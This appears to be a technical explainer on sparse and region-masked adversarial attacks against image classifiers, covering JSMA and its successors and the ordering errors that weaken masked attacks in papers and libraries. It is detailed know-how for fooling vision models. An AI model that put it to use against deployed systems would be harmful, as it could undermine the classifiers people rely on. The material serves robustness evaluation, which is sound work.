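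The two kinds of map overlap. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues ran their attack on a blank image, turning on pixels until the network classified it as a chosen digit. A person can recognise the digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, but for the other digits the pixels don't clearly form the shape.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) starts by computing the network's Jacobian, also called the forward derivative. Papernot and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network trained on the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The forward derivative has a narrow spike there and is close to zero over most of the input range, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change has a large effect.

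JSMA is a targeted attack. For a target class t, it needs two numbers for each feature i:

aᵢ = ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ, and bᵢ = the sum of ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t,

where the z's are the logits. The first number is the rate at which the target's logit rises as the feature increases, and the second is the same rate for all the other logits together. A feature is worth increasing if aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative. These are the two sign conditions. A feature that violates either gets a score of zero, and any other feature gets

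Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ|.

A second map, for features the attacker should decrease, reverses both conditions.

Few single pixels satisfy both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. It adds the two pixels' a values and the two pixels' b values, then applies the same conditions and product to the sums. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another with a = −0.5 and b = −6. The first fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second because it slightly lowers the target. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which passes with a score of 26.55.

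At each iteration, the attack recomputes the derivatives, finds the highest-scoring pair of pixels in its search domain and changes both by a set amount θ. It then removes from the domain any pixel that has reached black or white. The attack stops when the model outputs the target label, when it reaches the maximum number of iterations, or when the domain is empty. The paper used θ = 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which turns every chosen pixel fully white. Each pixel therefore leaves the domain as soon as the attack changes it, and the attack never reverses a change.

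Allowing an attack only to increase features, or only to decrease them, can severely limit it. In the six-feature example, let the correct class have the score f and the wrong class −f. Increasing a feature helps the attacker only if its weight is negative, which leaves the second and fourth features. Raising both to 1 lowers the score by 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, to 0.2, and the attack fails because no useful features remain. The decreasing version changes the first and third features, which lowers the score by 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, and succeeds.

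### The original results

In November 2015, Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network, with the MNIST digits. They tried to make the network classify each of 30,000 digits as each of the other nine, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 of the 784. It succeeded in 97.10% of the attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32.

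The version that decreases pixel intensities succeeded only 64.7% of the time, in a smaller test of 9,000 attempts. For the increasing version, ones and sevens were the hardest targets, and zeros, twos and eights were the hardest starting digits, which fits an attack that can add white strokes but can't erase them.

The perturbations left visible speckles on the digits, so researchers asked 349 people on an online work platform what they saw. Participants correctly read 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits in which the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels. Accuracy fell to 71% when the attack changed more.

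The 97% figure depends on the particular network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) trained a LeNet-5 slightly more accurate than the original network, and JSMA succeeded on only 87% of attempts with the same pixel limit. JSMA succeeded on 96.7% of attempts against a second network, which was half a percentage point less accurate than the first and about as accurate as the original.

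### What the Jacobian and the pair search cost

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes JSMA as very slow, while Combey and colleagues describe it as relatively fast and report generating nine adversarial digits in two seconds on a laptop. Most of this disagreement is due to differences in input size.

| Input | Features | Classes | Entries in the Jacobian | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
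| MNIST digit | 784 | 10 | 7,840 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 10 | 30,720 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet photograph, as Inception v3 takes it | 268,203 | 1,000 | 268 million | 36 billion |

The size of the Jacobian grows with the number of features times the number of classes. JSMA also searches pairs of features at every iteration, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An ImageNet photograph has 342 times as many features as a digit image, and so about 117,000 times as many pairs. Wiyatno and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner found the attack needed too much computation to run on ImageNet models.

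The Jacobian is the smaller problem, because an attacker with one fixed target doesn't need all of it. The score depends on the other classes only through their sum, which one backward pass can differentiate. A second pass gives the target's derivatives, so two passes are enough for any number of classes. No similar shortcut removes the pair search, but that search is small for an image of a digit. Papernot and colleagues made each adversarial digit in under a second, and building the saliency map took the most computation.

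### Maximal JSMA and the choice of output

Wiyatno and Xu removed the attacker's need to choose a target class and the direction of pixel changes in advance. Their non-targeted version lowers the score of the true class and stops once the model assigns any wrong label. At every iteration, their Maximal JSMA scores each pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then makes the highest-scoring change. It also records past changes so that it doesn't move a pixel back and forth.

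On undefended MNIST networks, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average and ordinary JSMA changed 17.9. On CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA changed more features than ordinary JSMA, 19.1 compared with 15.5. The figures for ordinary JSMA count only the easiest target class for each image, which takes nine runs of the attack to find. Maximal JSMA needs one run, though each iteration uses the whole Jacobian.

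The same experiments, by Wiyatno and Xu, cast doubt on the original attack's use of logits. JSMA changed 52.0 pixels per MNIST digit when it used logits and 17.9 when it used softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues had differentiated the logits because they found that the softmax distorts the derivatives.

The formulas suggest why. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the others lose, and bᵢ always equals −aᵢ. The two sign conditions become one, and the best pair is simply the two pixels with the largest derivatives, with no search needed. The derivative of the target's probability pₜ is

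∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = pₜ · (∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − the sum of pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ over all classes k),

which weights each class by its current probability. The logit version gives every rival class the same weight, including those the model has already ruled out.

Probabilities stop changing with the input once the model is very confident, a weakness that defensive distillation exposed. Against distilled networks, every softmax version that Wiyatno and Xu tried succeeded on at most 0.1% of MNIST digits, while the logit versions succeeded on 98.7% to 100%. They point out that the logit results contradict Carlini and Wagner's earlier report.

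### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Combey and colleagues kept the logits but brought the probabilities in as weights. Their Weighted JSMA replaces bᵢ with

the sum of pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ over all classes k other than t.

In an invented example with ten classes, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, the target class 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01, and the other seven classes zero. Increasing one pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1, lowers class 1's at a rate of 2, does not change class 3's, and raises each of the other seven at a rate of 0.5. JSMA sums the rates for the non-target classes, gets −2 + 3.5 = 1.5, and rejects the pixel because the sum is positive. Weighted JSMA first multiplies each rate by the class's probability, gets 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and accepts the pixel. Accepting it is the better decision because class 1 is the only serious rival to the target.

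By the same formula, the weighted map should still work on a network whose probabilities have rounded to 1 and 0, because the sum then contains only the derivative of the current class's logit, which doesn't vanish.

Taylor JSMA also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much the feature can still increase. An attack that turns its chosen pixels fully white changes each one by this amount, so the product estimates the effect of the whole change. Without this factor, the method can choose a light grey pixel with a large derivative over a black pixel that could increase much more.

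Both variants did better than JSMA on the test images of both datasets. The table gives the success rate and the average number of features changed in successful attempts. A colour pixel counts as three features.

| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success | 87.3% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, features changed | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, success | 84.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
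| CIFAR-10, features changed | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |

These averages probably understate the improvement, since the newer attacks also succeeded on harder images, which JSMA's average leaves out. Taylor JSMA was also faster when attacking 1,000 digits one at a time, taking 2,797 seconds compared with JSMA's 3,964, because it needed fewer iterations. But in a single batch of 1,000, each method took about 250 seconds, since a batch runs until its slowest image is finished.

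### The Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack

Carlini and Wagner instead started with every feature and discarded those that contribute least. They couldn't put the ℓ0 size into their objective because it counts a change of 0.001 and a change of 1 the same. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. As Combey and colleagues describe it, the attack finds a successful perturbation with the ℓ2 method, removes features that have little effect on the classification, and repeats with those that remain.

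In the six-feature example, the ℓ2 solution changes all six features, but the fifth and sixth together account for less than 2% of the fall in the score. The attacker drops them, solves the ℓ2 problem again for the remaining four, and continues. With only the first two left, the solution is (−0.352, 0.264, 0, 0, 0, 0). Changing either feature alone can't lower the score enough, so the attack stops. It chooses the same two features as the greedy attack but divides the change more evenly between them.

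This method needs no pair search, and Wiyatno and colleagues report that it works on ImageNet without difficulty. It is slow, however, because it solves a full optimisation problem after each round of removals. Combey and colleagues tested it on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly. They found that it succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 25 features on average, compared with about 37 for Taylor JSMA on the larger test set. It took around an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples from one image. Their own attacks did the same task in 100 seconds, so they conclude that their attacks were at least 54 times faster.

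That factor is specific to the programs and hardware tested. The same paper cites Carlini and Wagner's estimate that their attack was about 20 times slower than JSMA. The trade-off was more favourable to saliency maps in an untargeted test on 1,000 images of German traffic signs. A version combining the weighted and maximal variants succeeded on 99.4% of the images, changed 15.5 features on average, and took under two hours. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 97.8%, changed 13.6 features on average, and took three days.

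### How far greedy attacks are from the minimum

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, showed that all these attacks often change far more pixels than they need to. Their CornerSearch attack uses no gradients. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, with each colour channel either fully off or fully on, and records the effect on the model's output. This takes 8,192 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack then combines changes at random, favouring those that had the largest effect on their own, and gradually increases the number of pixels until the label changes.

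The method was compared with JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SparseFool, which approximates the decision boundary as linear and minimises the perturbation's ℓ1 size instead of the number of changed pixels. In this comparison, a colour pixel counts once, however many of its channels change.

| Attack | Median pixels changed, MNIST | Median pixels changed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 46 | 47 |
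| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 44 | 11 |
| SparseFool | 12 | 12 |
| CornerSearch | 7 | 2 |

CornerSearch needed to change no more than two of the 1,024 pixels in half of the CIFAR-10 images, while JSMA typically changed more than twenty times as many. CornerSearch stopped at 50 pixels, so it failed on 2.6% of the digits and 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. It is also slow on large images, where SparseFool ran about 55 times faster.

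### PGD with an ℓ0 projection

Greedy attacks can't undo a bad choice. Croce and Hein adapted PGD to a limit of k pixels, which addresses this problem with less computation than CornerSearch. Their attack, PGD₀, takes an ordinary gradient step on all pixels, then moves the result to the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

This projection is easy to compute. The attack first clips every pixel to the valid range. For each pixel, it then calculates how much the squared distance from the unprojected point would increase if that pixel returned to its original value. It keeps the k pixels with the largest increases and restores the others. Since it repeats the selection after every step, a better pixel can replace one chosen earlier.

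With a budget of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, PGD₀ reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 7.0%, while SparseFool reduced it to 57.0% and CornerSearch to 2.2%. PGD₀ was less effective on larger images. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a budget of 100 pixels, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 64.0% for CornerSearch.

*SegPAR* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks against image segmentation, says that PGD₀ tends to get stuck in local optima because the set of images within an ℓ0 budget is not convex. If two images each differ from the original in k pixels, their midpoint can differ from it in 2k. The projection probably adds to the problem, because a pixel already in the perturbation has built up a large change over many steps, and a new pixel's change must exceed that in a single step or be reset to zero.

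### Sparse-PGD: separating position from magnitude

Sparse-PGD, or sPGD, avoids this problem by storing the position and magnitude of the changes separately. The perturbation is δ = s ⊙ u, where u holds a proposed change for every pixel and s holds 1 for the k selected pixels and 0 for the rest. An attacker can't take gradient steps on a list of zeros and ones, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores with the gradient, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. A pixel with a high enough score can be selected even if the attack has never changed it before. When progress stalls, the attack draws a new selection.

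*SegPAR* describes two ways of updating the magnitudes. The projected gradient updates only the selected pixels. The unprojected gradient updates the others too, so they can already have useful values when the attack selects them. Neither is always stronger. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that when the attack could change 10 pixels, an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 0.2% accuracy against the projected version and 4.0% against the unprojected one. On one network trained for ℓ2 robustness, with 20 pixels, the unprojected version was slightly stronger, leaving 5.8% accuracy compared with 6.3%.

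### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed features

PGD₀ and sPGD are fixed-budget attacks. σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2025, is a minimum-norm attack, so the attacker doesn't have to choose k in advance. It gets past the flatness of the ℓ0 count by replacing it with a smooth approximation, the sum over all features of

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The slope of this count is no longer zero, so the optimiser can lower the count and the classification loss together.

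A smooth penalty tends to shrink small changes without removing them, and a thousand tiny changes still have an ℓ0 size of 1,000. σ-zero therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. It raises the threshold while the altered input fools the model, so that fewer features are changed, and lowers it when the attack fails, so that more can change. Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack, it removes changes during a single optimisation instead of starting a new one after each round of removal.

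### Where the gradient misleads a sparse attack

All these methods rely on the first-order approximation, yet a sparse attack often changes a pixel as much as possible. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error. If λ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the pixel's colour, and the image has C colour channels, the first-order estimate can be wrong by up to λC/2. The gradient is reliable only where the predicted effect exceeds this bound.

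The researchers measured the errors directly rather than estimating λ. They stopped a search partway, tested single-pixel changes with forward passes, and recorded how each change affected the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel to the perturbation was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it was between −0.21 and 0.04.

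The highest-ranked pixels could be the worst ones to change. On two of the ImageNet models, the gradient predicted that changing the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. JSMA always picks the pixels at the top of its ranking, so it would be a poor choice for models like these.

The gradient predicted the effect of removing a pixel much better than the effect of adding one. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removal and 0.06 to 0.12 for addition. This may partly explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works by removal, ends up with fewer features than JSMA.

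The researchers used these measurements to build an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS). At each step, it swaps some of its k pixels for others. It chooses them at random but with a bias based on the gradient ranking, which it follows more closely when removing pixels than when adding them. The sign of the gradient sets each new pixel's colour. GRS then evaluates the model and keeps the swap only if the margin falls, so a misleading gradient wastes a step but can't make the perturbation worse.

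The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the 17 models tested, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels only once, on the original image. Sparse-RS makes random swaps without using gradients and keeps those that improve the loss.

| Model and pixel budget | GreedyPixel | PGD₀ | σ-zero | sPGD, better version | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ robustness, 20 pixels | 49.3% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
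| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD, 20 pixels | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended, 50 pixels | 42.2% | 48.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ robustness, 50 pixels | 58.6% | 55.1% | 37.2% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

σ-zero is at some disadvantage under a fixed pixel budget because it uses part of its computation to shrink perturbations that already fit. GreedyPixel doesn't have this disadvantage, and its results show how much an attacker can lose by fixing the order of the pixels at the start. GRS didn't always give the strongest result. On one of the CIFAR-10 models, counting an image as broken if either version of sPGD or Sparse-RS broke it gave a significantly stronger result than GRS, though it took up to 7/3 as much computation.

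Most of GRS's strength comes from checking each swap before accepting it. When the researchers let it accept every swap, accuracy under attack rose by 9 to 29 points, depending on the model. On the network trained against sPGD, the gradient ranked both additions and removals backwards, yet GRS did better when it used the gradient than when it ignored it. The researchers have no explanation for this result.

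## Restricting the update to the permitted region

To apply a mask to the attacks described so far, the attacker sets the gradient to zero on the protected features and then takes the usual step. Most mistakes happen elsewhere in the attack, such as in the random start or the normalisation, where applying the mask too late wastes part of the perturbation budget.

### Why masking the gradient is enough

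With a mask, the first-order change in the loss is g · (M⊙δ). Each term of this sum is gᵢMᵢδᵢ, so it makes no difference whether the mask multiplies the perturbation or the gradient:

g · (M⊙δ) = (M⊙g) · δ ≤ ε × the dual norm of M⊙g.

This bound is Hölder's inequality with M⊙g in place of g. Making the same replacement in the earlier formula gives the step that attains the bound. The step is zero wherever M is 0, so it already obeys the restriction, and no other perturbation of the permitted features within the budget has a larger first-order gain.

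Suppose the attacker in the six-feature example cannot change the first feature, so M = (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The masked weights are (0, −3, 2, −1, 0.5, 0.5). Their absolute values add up to 7, so the sign step needs an ℓ∞ budget of 2.2 / 7, or about 0.314, up from 0.2. The masked weight vector has a Euclidean length of √14.5, or about 3.81, which raises the ℓ2 budget from 0.398 to 0.578.

In a deep network, the guarantee is only as good as the linear approximation. This tends to be less accurate under a mask, because the permitted features must change more to compensate for the protected ones, which stay fixed.

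### Masked FGSM and PGD

The masked fast gradient sign method is

x′ = x + ε · M⊙sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function treats each feature separately and sign(0) is 0, so the attacker can apply the mask before or after taking the sign. PGD repeats the masked step, and there are a few more points in it where protected features could change.

```
δ ← random point within the budget, drawn over the permitted features only
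repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    g ← M ⊙ ∇ₓL(x + δ, y)
    δ ← δ + α · step(g)
    δ ← nearest perturbation to δ with size at most ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
return M ⊙ (x + δ) + (1 − M) ⊙ x
```

The function step(g) is sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget and g / ‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget. The projection scales δ down in ℓ2 and clips each entry in ℓ∞, and both operations leave zero entries at zero. A perturbation that starts at zero on the protected features and receives only masked steps therefore stays at zero there. The last line still copies the original values back into the protected features, in case an earlier line contains a mistake.

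The projection has to act on the total perturbation. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, give a masked PGD formula that projects each step instead. If the step size is below ε, that projection has no effect, and after enough steps a pixel can change by many times the budget. The formula also limits each entry to between 0 and ε, which would rule out darkening a pixel. The error is probably only in the printed formula. Their measured success rate rises from 16% at ε = 8/255 to 82% with no limit, so the budget evidently did restrict the attack they ran.

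Some masked attacks deliberately have no perturbation budget. For example, in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) multiply each sign step by a mask and limit only the range of pixel values.

### Masked Carlini-Wagner and JSMA

The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps pixels valid by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimising v. The masked version does this only for the permitted features:

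x′ = M ⊙ ½(tanh(v) + 1) + (1 − M) ⊙ x.

The protected part of x′ doesn't depend on v, so its gradient with respect to v is zero, and the penalty ‖x′ − x‖₂² measures only changes to the permitted region. The loss and the binary search over c are unchanged.

Putting the mask inside the tanh changes the pixels it is meant to protect. Arvinte and colleagues print the perturbation as ½(tanh(M⊙v) + 1) − x. Where M is 0, tanh(0) is 0, so the altered value is ½ regardless of the original value, and every protected pixel turns mid-grey. Again, the code probably didn't follow the printed formula. The attack changed a patch of 6 × 6 pixels in a 32 × 32 colour picture, which leaves 2,964 protected values. If greying moved each by 0.1, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation would be 5.4, but the reported averages are between about 0.25 and 0.4.

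Applying an unmasked change of variables to the whole image causes a smaller error, because the hyperbolic tangent never quite reaches −1 or 1 and so can't represent a pure black or pure white pixel exactly. Converting a protected white pixel to v and back gives a value slightly below 1.

JSMA already keeps a search domain, the list of features it may still change. In the masked version, this list starts with only the permitted features. This leaves far fewer pairs to score. If a quarter of the pixels of an MNIST digit are permitted, the attack starts with 196 candidates and 19,110 pairs, compared with 306,936 pairs for the whole image. Each backward pass takes about as much computation as before, since it still runs through the whole network.

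An attacker who instead scores all pairs of pixels and then drops the protected pixel from the highest-scoring pair can lower the target's score. In the earlier example from Papernot and colleagues, the second pixel lowered the target's score and passed the selection test only because of its partner. If that partner is protected, the attack changes only the pixel that lowers the score.

### Order of operations

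The same problem arises whenever an attack compares features with one another or combines them into a single number, so the attacker has to apply the mask before that step.

An attacker who changes only the features with the largest gradient entries has to mask the gradient before choosing them. Suppose the attacker in the six-feature example may change two features by up to 0.5 each, and the first feature is protected. If the attacker masks before ranking, the best two remaining features are the second and third, and changing them lowers the score by 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, more than the 2.2 needed. An attacker who ranks before masking picks the first and second features, but the mask then cancels the change to the first, so the score falls by only 1.5 and the attack fails. With an ℓ1 budget, which goes entirely to the largest entry, the same mistake produces no change. PGD₀ avoids the mistake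 if each step is masked, because protected pixels then don't change, so keeping them gains nothing and they rank last. Sparse-PGD ranks pixels by a separate score, so the attacker has to exclude protected pixels from that ranking too.

**ℓ2 normalisation.** An ℓ2 step divides the gradient by its length. If that length includes the protected features, the masked step is too short. With the first feature protected, the attacker needs an ℓ2 budget of 0.578. Dividing by the full length of 5.52 and then masking gives a step of length 0.398, which lowers the score by 1.52 and leaves it at 0.68, so the attack fails although its budget was sufficient. In an iterative attack, the shortfall acts like a smaller step size. The eyeglass frames of Wu and colleagues permit changes to 6.5% of the pixels. If the gradient is spread evenly over the image, this error would leave each step at about a quarter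 of its intended length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25).

Release 1.5.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, corrected this order in all its FGSM and PGD attacks. The attacks now mask the gradient before normalising it, so users can compare the perturbation's size directly with ε. Masked ℓ2 results from earlier versions may therefore overstate how robust models were.

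**DeepFool.** DeepFool uses the length of the gradient to find the nearest class boundary and to set the step size. *ExploreADV* (Luo, 2022), a master's thesis, adapts the attack to restricted regions. It computes the nearest boundary and the step size from the whole gradient, then clips the result to the permitted changes. In the six-feature example, the whole gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 11, so the ℓ∞ step is 2.2 / 11 = 0.2 per feature. After clipping, this step lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.8. Each later step also leaves 4/11 of the remaining score, so the attack approaches the boundary without reaching it. Dividing instead by 7, the ℓ1 norm over the permitted features, reaches the boundary in one step.

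The choice of boundary can go wrong more seriously, because a rival class may be close only through the protected features. Suppose two rivals both trail the current class by 1. The absolute gradient differences add up to 10 for the first rival, with only 1 in the permitted region, and to 5 for the second, with 4 in the permitted region. The first rival looks closer when distances are computed from the whole gradient, at 0.1 against 0.2. Within the permitted region the distances are 1 and 0.25, so the attacker should aim for the second. Luo's system stops without a result if DeepFool finds nothing within its allotted iterations. He acknowledges that more iterations might have found something, so a failure is weak evidence that a region is safe.

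Drawing a random starting change for every feature and then masking it is harmless in ℓ∞, because each feature's change is drawn independently. In ℓ2, all the features share one budget, so masking shortens the starting perturbation. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, draws a random point from the ℓ2 ball over all features and masks it afterwards. With 6.5% of the features permitted, the starting perturbation is about a quarter of the intended length. Later steps can still use the whole budget, but several restarts will begin close together and explore less than the evaluator expects.

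**Momentum and optimiser state.** The momentum method of Dong and colleagues divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm before adding it to the running total. If the norm covers the whole input, an iteration with very large derivatives in the protected region adds almost nothing to the total in the permitted region. Masking the gradient before dividing prevents this and keeps the running total at zero for every protected feature. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which store averages of past gradients for each feature, also leave a feature unchanged if its gradient has always been zero.

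If the mask changes partway through the attack, as it does when an attacker tries a patch in several places, the running total of gradients still includes those from the old location. These will keep changing features that are now protected, so the attacker has to reset or mask the running total whenever the patch moves.

Multiplying the gradient by a mask that is zero at protected features fails if the gradient overflows at one of them. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity and zero times NaN both give NaN, an invalid value, so the masked gradient still contains an invalid entry. Normalizing the gradient then spreads NaN to every feature. Replacing protected entries with zero, instead of multiplying them by zero, avoids this.

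### Masking each step or trimming the result

In single-step FGSM, perturbing the whole input and then restoring the protected features gives the same result as restricting the update to the permitted features, because the attack computes the gradient only once, at the original input. If an iterative attack restores the protected features only at the end, it computes its later gradients at inputs where those features have already changed. It therefore optimises the permitted features to work together with changes that the attacker then removes.

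A small invented example shows how bad this can get. Let u be the change to a permitted feature and v the change to a protected one, and let the loss rise by

0.15u + v − uv.

The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and takes sign steps of 0.1. Without a mask, the first two steps raise both features to 0.2. The slope of the loss in u is 0.15 − v, which is now −0.05, so later steps lower u. The attack ends at u = −0.3 and v = 0.3, where the loss is 0.345 higher than at the start. Resetting the protected feature v to 0 then puts the loss 0.045 below its starting value, so the trimmed perturbation makes the model more confident in the correct answer. If the mask is applied at every step, v stays at 0, the slope in u stays at 0.15, and the attack reaches u = 0.3, where the loss is 0.045 higher than at the start.

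Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) use both procedures in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*. To attack the Inception v3 classifier, they set ε to zero inside a box around the object, so PGD optimises only the pixels outside it. To make training images, they run PGD on the whole picture and then restrict the finished perturbation to the permitted pixels.

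This difference may affect how we read the CIFAR-10 results. Attacking the whole picture raised an ordinary network's loss to 54.0, while attacking everything except the middle raised it to only 2.96. If the test images were made the same way as the training images, some of that gap could come from trimming rather than from protecting the middle. A trimmed attack can have a low success rate even when the region isn't hard to attack.

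### A separate budget for each feature

The attacker can have a separate limit for each feature, |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, instead of one budget and a mask. Luo calls this a mask-constraint. A feature with a limit of zero cannot change, and setting εᵢ = εMᵢ gives exactly the masked ℓ∞ problem. The best first-order step moves each feature by its own limit in the direction of its derivative, and the projection clips each feature to between xᵢ − εᵢ and xᵢ + εᵢ.

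In this form, the projection restores the protected features at every iteration before the next gradient is computed, so the result is the same as masking each step, even if the attacker forgot to do so. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker should set the protected entries to zero before shrinking the perturbation to length ε, because the reverse order gives up length that the permitted features could have used.

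Individual limits can also express partial protection, as Biggio and Roli's bounds do. The rectangle attack of Wu and colleagues sets the limit to zero outside the rectangle and to a chosen ε inside it, up to the full pixel range. When ε is the full range, adding a perturbation to the region is equivalent to replacing it, which can be written as (1 − M)⊙x + M⊙p, where p holds the new pixels. Luo notes that LaVAN, an attack that covers 2% of an image with visible noise, replaces pixels in this way.

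Other limits depend on the image. People notice noise more easily on a smooth surface than on a textured one, so Luo's system can measure how much the pixel values vary around each pixel and allow smaller changes where they vary little. Croce and Hein's sparse attack, as Luo describes it, measures the variation along the row and along the column and bases the limit on the smaller of the two, so a pixel on a straight horizontal or vertical edge can't change.

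None of these limits accounts for rules that connect features, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. An attack on such data may have to correct the dependent features after each step.

### Soft weights and penalties

To discourage changes to a region without forbidding them, an evaluator can replace the zeros in the mask with a small weight such as 0.1. The weight can slow the changes, but only a limit on the total change restricts where the attack can end up. If the attacker multiplies the gradient by the weight and then takes the sign, the weight has no effect, because 0.1g and g have the same sign. If the attacker applies the weight after taking the sign, the feature moves a tenth as far at each step, but it can still reach the full budget in ten times as many steps.

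The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the loss. Suppose the penalty is λwᵢδᵢ², where wᵢ is large for features the evaluator wants to keep and λ sets the overall strength. To first order, the attacker gains gᵢδᵢ from changing feature i, and the best compromise is

δᵢ = gᵢ / (2λwᵢ).

This change shrinks as the weight grows but is zero only when gᵢ is zero. A penalty on the absolute change, λwᵢ|δᵢ|, can produce exact zeros. For a small change, the attacker then gains |gᵢ| per unit and incurs a penalty of λwᵢ per unit, so the attacker leaves the feature unchanged whenever |gᵢ| is below λwᵢ. Luo describes a published distance of this kind, with a weight of 1 divided by the standard deviation of the surrounding pixels. A feature with a large enough derivative will still change.

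Luo's system can also loosen its limits. If the attack has not succeeded after a set number of iterations, the system multiplies every feature's limit by a constant factor and continues. Limits of zero stay at zero, so protected features remain protected. But the small limits in smooth areas can grow, so they influence where changes go without capping their size.

### What attack libraries offer

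Several libraries accept a mask, but they differ in the shapes they allow. In Captum, FGSM and PGD take an optional mask of ones and zeros, and perturb every feature if none is given. The mask must have the same shape as the input, so a colour image needs an entry for each channel of each pixel. According to its documentation, heart-library also accepts a smaller mask and repeats it to fit the input, for instance across all the images in a batch. Sharing a mask this way is convenient when every image has the same permitted region, but wrong when the object is in a different place in each.

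Captum's PGD takes a sign step even when the user chooses an ℓ2 budget, and uses the ℓ2 norm only for the projection. This avoids the normalisation error but makes the step length depend on the size of the permitted region. A sign step of α on k features has an ℓ2 length of α√k, so cutting the permitted region from 150,000 values to 1,500 makes each step ten times shorter. An evaluator who uses the same α for masks of different sizes is therefore also comparing attacks with different ℓ2 step lengths. Captum also treats any derivative no larger than one millionth as zero. The cross-entropy gradient of a very confident model is tiny, so a masked attack may leave the input unchanged even though the sign of the gradient was usable.

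The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox extended PGD's mask to tasks other than classification in release 1.4.2. In the toolbox's patch attacks, however, the mask marks where the centre of the patch may go, according to the *art.attacks.evasion* documentation. A patch 50 pixels wide centred on the edge of the marked area extends 25 pixels beyond it. To keep the whole patch inside a permitted region, the user has to shrink the mask by half the patch's width on every side, and by more if the attack rotates the patch.

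In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, a mask may apply to the output instead of the input. The FGSM code in the Segmentation Robustness Framework leaves pixels without a valid label out of the loss, then adds the sign step to the entire image. Masking the loss does not prevent any part of the input from changing, because the predicted label of each pixel depends on many surrounding pixels.

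Some attacks have no mask setting. The torchattacks documentation lists only a model, a budget and a step size as settings for FFGSM, a variant of FGSM. In MindArmour, an attack library for the MindSpore framework, the gradient function normalises its result before returning it, so a user who multiplies that result by a mask is applying the mask after normalisation, when it should be applied before.

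A general remedy is to put the mask into the model. The evaluator defines a new model F′(z) = F(M⊙z + (1 − M)⊙x), whose output does not depend on the protected features of z. By the chain rule, its gradient is M⊙∇F, so the library applies any normalisation or ranking to a gradient that is already masked. The library may still change the protected features in z, so the evaluator has to copy their original values into the final result. A random ℓ2 start remains a problem, because random changes to the protected features use up part of the budget.

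### Checking that the protected values are unchanged

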